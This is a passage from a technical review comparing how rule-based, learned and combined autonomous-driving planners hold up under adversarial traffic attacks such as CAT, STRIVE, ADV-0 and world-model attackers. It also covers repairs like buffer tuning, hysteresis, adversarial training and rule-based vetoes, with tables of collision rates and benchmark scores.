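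Developing an attack on one planner can also distort a comparison. Jing and colleagues tuned CrashDojo's strength on IDM, so any resulting bias should have made the attack more effective against IDM. But Flow Planner made contact with the attacker nearly twice as often as IDM did, so this bias doesn't explain Flow Planner's weakness. *World Models as Adversaries* has the opposite bias, because it trained its attackers against a single learned planner, whose behaviour stayed fixed, before testing them on others.

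Nie and colleagues show how much such a match can matter, even among policies of the same kind. They trained one policy on CAT's attacks and another on hand-written attacks, then tested each policy on both sets of attacks.

| Policy trained on | Crashes under CAT's attacks | Crashes under hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAT's attacks | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |

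Each policy looks safer under the attack it trained on, so a tester who used only one of the two attacks would get the opposite ranking from a tester who used only the other.

The learned planners in these comparisons are often old or weak. The lane-change policy dates from 2020, and UniAD's planner from 2023. Look lists a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, that scored 44.9 on the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, 3 points more than the best textbook planner. Some of the rule-based planners are even older, which makes the comparisons less unfair. IDM's formula is from 2000, and Look's planners come from textbooks. But comparing an old formula with an old network is a poor guide to the combined planners that several companies now put on the road.

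The most important omission from these comparisons is unnecessary stopping, the main criticism of rule-based planners. None of the attacks tried to make a planner stop when it had a safe way forward. The lane-change attackers came closest, because they lost 100 points if the lane change was completed and gained only 50 for a crash. They prevented or disrupted 92.9 per cent of the gap rule's attempts, but the published results don't show how many of those runs had a usable gap. If none did, the rule was right to refuse. If half did, it failed without good reason in about 46 per cent of all runs, a serious weakness that a crash count would miss.

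The tests with parked cars count both failures and so give a less one-sided picture, but they involved no search. A fair comparison would require running an attack that looks for unnecessary stops, as PlanFuzz does, against both kinds of planner, with the same limits on what it may place and how many attempts it gets.

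## How each kind of planner is repaired, and what combining them does

When a rule-based planner fails, an engineer can trace the failure to the rule responsible and change it. Nobody can single out the weights in a network that caused a crash, but retraining the network may correct many related failures at once. Either repair does little good if it only covers the scenes already found, because an adversary can search for new ones.

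### Moving a threshold

Arithmetic is enough to predict the effect of repairing Apollo's lane check. The car is 2.11 metres wide and the check adds a buffer of 0.4 metres per side, so when two boxes stand on the lane lines, the car drives on only if the gap between them is at least 2.91 metres. With any buffer below 0.295 metres, the car would drive through a 2.7-metre gap, so a new search limited to pairs of boxes outside a lane of that width would never find one that stops it. A guarantee like this is much harder to get for a retrained network.

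However, the guarantee assumes exact measurements. Suppose the planner bases its decision on a single measurement of the gap, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 15 centimetres (an invented value). The table shows what happens in 1,000 encounters with a gap of 2.10 metres, a centimetre too narrow for the car, and in 1,000 with a gap of 2.70 metres, which leaves almost 30 centimetres on each side.

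| Buffer per side | Gap must measure at least | Drives into the 2.10 m gap | Stops at the 2.70 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 2.91 m | 0 | 919 |
| 0.3 m | 2.71 m | 0 | 527 |
| 0.2 m | 2.51 m | 3 | 103 |
| 0.1 m | 2.31 m | 81 | 5 |

Shrinking the buffer from 0.4 to 0.2 metres seems worthwhile, because it prevents 816 unnecessary stops and adds 3 collisions. Shrinking it further to 0.1 metres prevents only 98 more stops and adds 78 collisions. More accurate measurements would reduce both unnecessary stops and collisions. With half the measurement error, a 0.2-metre buffer would lead to about 6 unnecessary stops and almost no collisions.

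An adversary can also choose the gap between the boxes. With a 0.2-metre buffer, boxes 2.5 metres apart would stop the car about half the time, although it would fit with almost 20 centimetres on either side. In a 2.7-metre lane, each box would have to stand 10 centimetres inside the line, which makes stopping easier to justify. The repair therefore makes the attack weaker and harder to disguise.

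### Context, hysteresis and smooth rules

One fix that PlanFuzz's developers suggested, making the buffer depend on speed, can cause a car to alternate between braking and speeding up. If the buffer is 0.2 metres plus 0.02 metres for every metre per second, as in the earlier example, a car approaching two boxes on the lines of a 2.7-metre lane could keep doing this around 4.75 m/s, possibly several times a second.

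Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for switching on and off, slows the switching between blocked and free. Suppose the planner treats the lane as blocked when the free space drops below 2.11 metres, and as free again only when it rises above 2.15 metres. The car then has to slow to 3.75 m/s before it may speed up, so its speed swings between 3.75 and 4.75 m/s instead of hovering around a single value.

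Hysteresis also helps with the invented lane-change rule that required 12 metres to the car behind. If the ego vehicle starts a lane change at 12 metres but aborts only below 9, a driver who wants it to start and abort repeatedly has to vary the gap by 3 metres instead of a few centimetres. But a driver who stays 11.9 metres behind can still block the lane change indefinitely. Hysteresis also reduces the safety margin, since the ego vehicle may now complete a lane change with a gap of 9.1 metres, which would have been too small to start one.

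A better repair for the boxes is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a speed limit. If *W* is the gap between the boxes in metres, the speed-dependent buffer fits on both sides as long as

$$v\le\frac{W-2.51}{0.04}$$

The car may then pass at 7.25 m/s through a 2.8-metre gap, at 4.75 m/s through 2.7 metres and at 2.25 m/s through 2.6 metres. Moving a box by a centimetre changes the speed by only 0.25 m/s. The adversary can still slow the car, but has to narrow the gap to 2.51 metres to stop it.

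Engineers can smooth a scoring function in the same way. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs a rule-based and a learned planner side by side, replaces nuPlan's pass-or-fail collision test with a score that falls with the share of the ego vehicle's area that would overlap the other object. An overlap of 5 per cent scores 0.95 and one of 60 per cent scores 0.40, so the planner can choose a graze over a full collision. It still drives the highest-scoring trajectory, so its choice can still switch abruptly where two trajectories tie.

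### Retuning STRIVE's target

Rempe and colleagues used the crashes STRIVE found to retune the rule-based planner they had attacked. They tried many combinations of settings, such as maximum speed and acceleration, and kept the one with the fewest collisions. They then tested the planner on ordinary and attacked scenes that they had not used for tuning.

| Version | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, attacked scenes | Impact speed, attacked scenes |
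|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Two sets of settings with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

A single new set of settings reduced collisions under attack, but the remaining collisions were harder and ordinary driving got worse. The researchers then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous situations and added a small learned component that chooses between the two sets based on the past 2 seconds of traffic. This kept most of the improvement and returned the collision rate in ordinary driving to its original level. An ideal switch, which changed settings 2 seconds before the expected collision, produced the same collision rates, so recognising danger better would not have helped.

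More than half the attacked scenes still ended in a collision. Most head-on and rear collisions happened with every combination of settings, because the planner can't change lanes. Fixing this requires adding a manoeuvre, not just changing settings. The test was also small. The percentages fit 24, 18 and 19 collisions in 35 scenes, though a multiple of 35 scenes would also fit. The attacked scenes all came from the original search, so the results don't show how well the repaired planner would withstand a new search.

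### Adversarial training

The learned counterpart of retuning is adversarial training, in which the planner practises against attacks. Researchers write it as a min-max problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the planner's weights and ψ for the attacker's. Ψ is the set of attacks that count as plausible, *r*ₜ is the planner's reward at time *t*, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less. The attacker looks for the traffic in which the planner does worst, and the planner learns to do as well as possible in that traffic.

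The worst attack changes as the planner learns. Suppose a planner crashes in 40 per cent of cut-ins and in 10 per cent of cases where the car ahead brakes. Retraining on cut-ins lowers the first rate to 10 per cent but raises the second to 25. The crash rate on the cut-in scenes has fallen by 30 points, but an adversary who searches again can switch to braking and still succeed 25 per cent of the time. To defend against the worst attack, the developer has to repeat the search as the planner improves.

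### ADV-0

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), does repeat it. Training takes place in a simulator on recorded Waymo scenes and cycles through these steps:

1. A traffic model proposes several paths for the attacking car.
2. The method estimates the planner's total reward *Ĵ* against each path by comparing the path with the planner's recent trajectories in that scene, which is much cheaper than simulating every drive.
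3. It picks a path at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$. Lowering the planner's reward by τ makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.
4. The planner trains against the chosen path by reinforcement learning.
5. From time to time, the traffic model learns to prefer the paths that hurt the current planner more, with a penalty for departing too far from ordinary traffic.

When τ was close to zero, the choice in step 3 was no longer random, so the planner always faced the worst path. It learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. Because the attacker lowers the planner's whole reward, an attack can also succeed by making the car stall at an intersection, so ADV-0 is one of the few methods that can find failures other than collisions.

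The researchers trained planners on replayed traffic, hand-written attacks, CAT's attacks or ADV-0, then tested each planner on all four and on SAGE's attacks. The table shows crash rates averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five training runs each.

| Tested in | Trained on replay | Trained on hand-written attacks | Trained on CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
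| Replayed traffic | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 without step 5 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

ADV-0 training helped planners against attacks they had not trained against, and it also improved ordinary driving. A stronger attacker that had gone through step 5 lowered the reward of fully trained planners by 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for planners trained without that step. This test is the closest any of these studies comes to a new search, although the stronger attacker is of the same type as the one used in training. The trained planner is still easy to exploit, since it crashes in more than a quarter of runs under three of the four attacks.

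The method also improved two existing planners trained by imitation. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent and SMART's from 39.6 to 30.5. Both completed slightly more of their routes, though the study reports some loss of efficiency.

The study proves a lower bound on how well the trained planner does in real traffic. According to the bound, the planner's expected reward is at least its reward under attack minus

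$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E[\mathrm{KL}]}$$

where *V*ₘₐₓ is the largest total reward it can expect and KL measures how far the attacker has moved from ordinary traffic. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor in front of the square root is about 140 times *V*ₘₐₓ. The bound is then informative only if the average KL is below roughly 0.00005, which leaves the attacker almost no room to attack. The evidence for ADV-0 is therefore its test results, not the proof.

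### Attackers built from a world model

A world model here is a network that predicts how all the traffic in a scene will move next. *World Models as Adversaries* turns one into an attacker by assigning one or two of its cars a hostile role. To work out how much each car contributes, the method replays the scene with that car driving normally and compares the results.

The target was the learned planner from *Plan-R1* (2025), which predicts its own movements one step at a time, as a language model predicts words. In a single round, the attackers learn against the original planner, then stay fixed while the planner retrains against them. Training both sides at the same time took 2.35 times as much computation, and one of the three runs failed.

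The table shows the results in simulated traffic on nuPlan's Test14-hard set. Higher is better in every column.

| Planner | Traffic | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | normal | 75.9 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Original | attacked | 71.7 | 88.2 | 82.8 |
| Retrained | normal | 77.7 | 93.4 | 83.6 |
| Retrained | attacked | 74.5 | 91.5 | 79.1 |

The attack lowered the retrained planner's score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the original. The retrained planner was 2.8 points ahead under attack, but it was already 1.8 points ahead in normal traffic, so most of its lead comes from better driving in general. It collided less but made less progress, even without an attack, which is the same trade-off as with Apollo's buffer.

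On the ordinary nuPlan benchmark, the overall score rose or stayed about the same. On the hard scenes, it rose from 77.5 to 80.1 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements. Training includes terms that penalise the planner for driving worse than before in normal traffic. Without them, its score on a random sample of scenes with reactive traffic fell from 90.7 to 88.6, and its robustness barely improved. The attackers had trained only against the original planner, so the study doesn't show whether new attackers could find weaknesses that the retraining left or created.

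### Scenes aimed at one planner

Seyam and colleagues needed only 50 scenes per planner. Each scene pairs an attack on that planner with an escape trajectory, which serves as the correct answer in training. The researchers mixed these scenes with ordinary nuScenes driving, at about 14 per cent of the examples, and retrained only the part of the network that plans. They also tested other kinds of training scenes, using 50 of each. The table shows collision rates in the closed-loop simulator NeuroNCAP.

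| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Ego vehicle recovers from small deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

DiffusionDrive benefited far more from attacks aimed at it than from anything else. For SparseDrive, attacks on the other planner worked nearly as well.

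NeuroNCAP is a better test than the training scenes because its scenarios are independent of the search that produced those scenes. But its scenarios are fixed, and the researchers didn't run their search again on the retrained planners. Another search would likely find more weaknesses. The first probably missed many, because the copy of DiffusionDrive that guided it predicted only 54 per cent of the real planner's collisions in ordinary driving.

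Retraining changed ordinary driving little on nuScenes. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 0.094 to 0.088 per cent, while its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 0.079 to 0.071 per cent, and its average distance rose from 0.57 to 0.58 metres. This check was open-loop, so it can't show whether the retrained planners now stop unnecessarily. NeuroNCAP is also a poor test of this, because stopping usually avoids its single attacking car. In a separate comparison on the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 33.1 per cent after it learned to brake as hard as possible every time, close to the 30.8 per cent it reached with worked-out escapes.

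### Letting rules select, refine or veto

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and apply rules to its output. In *selection*, the network proposes several trajectories and a hand-written program picks one. PLUTO, an imitation planner, works this way. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes how PLUTO's program simulates each proposal, scores it for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, and combines that score with the network's confidence. In *refinement*, the rules alter the proposal. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), which introduced Diffusion Planner, uses an existing module to shift the network's trajectory by various offsets and score all the versions. In a *veto*, the rules can reject a proposal and fall back on another trajectory or an emergency stop.

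A related design switches between complete planners. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Closed for routine driving and switches to a learned planner in unusual situations. The paper tests this with its own diffusion model and with existing planners such as PlanTF.

The table shows scores on nuPlan's Test14-hard scenes with and without the rule-based part. In the first two columns of scores, the other cars replay their recorded movements, and in the last two they react to the ego vehicle. The figures for Diffusion Planner without refinement come from Look.

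| Learned planner | Rule-based part | Replayed, without | Replayed, with | Reactive, without | Reactive, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | refinement | 7.1 | 68.7 | 6.7 | 67.1 |
| PLUTO | selection | 70.0 | 80.1 | 59.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | refinement | 76.0 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| PlanTF | switching with PDM-Closed | 69 | 77 | 61 | 80 |

PDM-Closed alone scored 65.1 and 75.2. PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF each did better in combination than PDM-Closed or the network did alone, so both parts contributed. GameFormer differs because its network could hardly drive without the rules. On nuPlan's more ordinary Val14 scenes, refinement also raised *Plan-R1*'s score from 89.0 to 94.7 in replayed traffic and from 87.7 to 93.5 in reactive traffic.

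No agent in this benchmark is trying to make the planner fail, so a higher score doesn't guarantee robustness, as the cut-in attacks in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* suggested. Look also points out that PDM-Closed scores its proposals with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's metric. The refinement module uses the same kind of scoring, so part of the gain may come from optimising for that metric.

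The rules also depend on assumptions about where the car drives. The Diffusion Planner paper reports collecting 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle that uses bicycle lanes and testing PLUTO on it. Rule-based selection lowered PLUTO's score on this data from 87.8 to 83.5 and led to more collisions. The paper attributes this kind of drop to designs made specifically for nuPlan.

### What a veto does to each kind of failure

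A veto makes collisions less likely, because a collision now requires both a dangerous proposal and a check that misses it. It can also make unnecessary stops more likely, because either the network or the check can cause one by itself. Suppose under some attack the network proposes a dangerous trajectory in 10 per cent of scenes and stops without reason in 5 per cent. The check misses a fifth of the dangerous trajectories and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If these errors are independent, collisions fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and unnecessary stops rise from 5 to about 9 per cent. An adversary will look for scenes in which both the network and the check fail, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

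Mosaic reduces the unnecessary stops by giving the car a second option. At every step, PDM-Closed and a planner called FlowDrive\* each propose a trajectory. The check rejects any trajectory predicted to end in an at-fault collision within 2 seconds, and the car follows the best remaining one. It makes an emergency stop only if both are rejected. In nuPlan tests, each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions and the combination had 16. On interPlan's harder scenes, the combination scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive\* and 41.2 for PDM-Closed.

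### Inherited thresholds

A combined planner can keep a rule's thresholds unchanged from an earlier planner. *FlowDrive* (2025) presents a purely learned planner and FlowDrive\*, a version with added processing. Le Large and colleagues found that FlowDrive\* contains exactly the same emergency rule as PDM-Closed. If the planner expects an at-fault collision within 2.0 seconds and the car is driving slower than 5 m/s, it brakes at 4.05 m/s². Anyone who can trigger this rule in PDM-Closed might also be able to trigger it in FlowDrive\*.

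Mosaic replaces the two copies with one shared check that works at any speed and brakes at 8 m/s². This probably prevents some collisions, but it also gives an adversary more opportunities to trigger hard braking. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s and is 15 metres from the point where its path crosses a pedestrian's. The pedestrian is 2.25 metres from that point and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, so both would arrive in 1.5 seconds. The check predicts people's movement at constant speed, so it predicts a collision even if the pedestrian intends to stop at the kerb. The old rule would not have applied at this speed. Under the new one, the car brakes hard if neither planner proposes a slower trajectory that passes the check. A careful driver would slow down too, but perhaps less sharply. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept the check simple and expect a real product to need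 a better one.

SAH-Drive uses two thresholds to classify each planner's score as excellent, ordinary or poor. If both planners score poorly, the learned one takes over. The system returns to PDM-Closed after PDM-Closed earns a set number of excellent scores in a row. Much like hysteresis, this keeps a single good score from switching control back. The learned planner also takes over when the car seems trapped behind another vehicle. An adversary could therefore stop in front of the car to trigger the learned planner and then attack its weaknesses, though Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

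### Attacks on combined planners

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* states that combined systems "inherit vulnerabilities from both paradigms", but it makes this general observation without testing it, and there is little direct evidence on the question. The 2020 lane-change planner was a combined planner in the broad sense, but its conventional software only carried out the network's decisions. Its many crashes are therefore not evidence about planners whose rules can select or reject a network's proposals. In *World Models as Adversaries*, PLUTO lost 3.0 points under attack and PDM-Closed lost 1.3, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of PLUTO's network from that of its rule-based selection.

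None of these attack studies tested the same learned planner with and without a rule-based check. Look suggests checking learned proposals for collisions at each moment of the planned drive. If such a check relied on UniAD's forecasts, it would have the same weakness as the best textbook planner. The forecasts don't include a car steering at the ego vehicle, so the check would approve a trajectory into that car's path.
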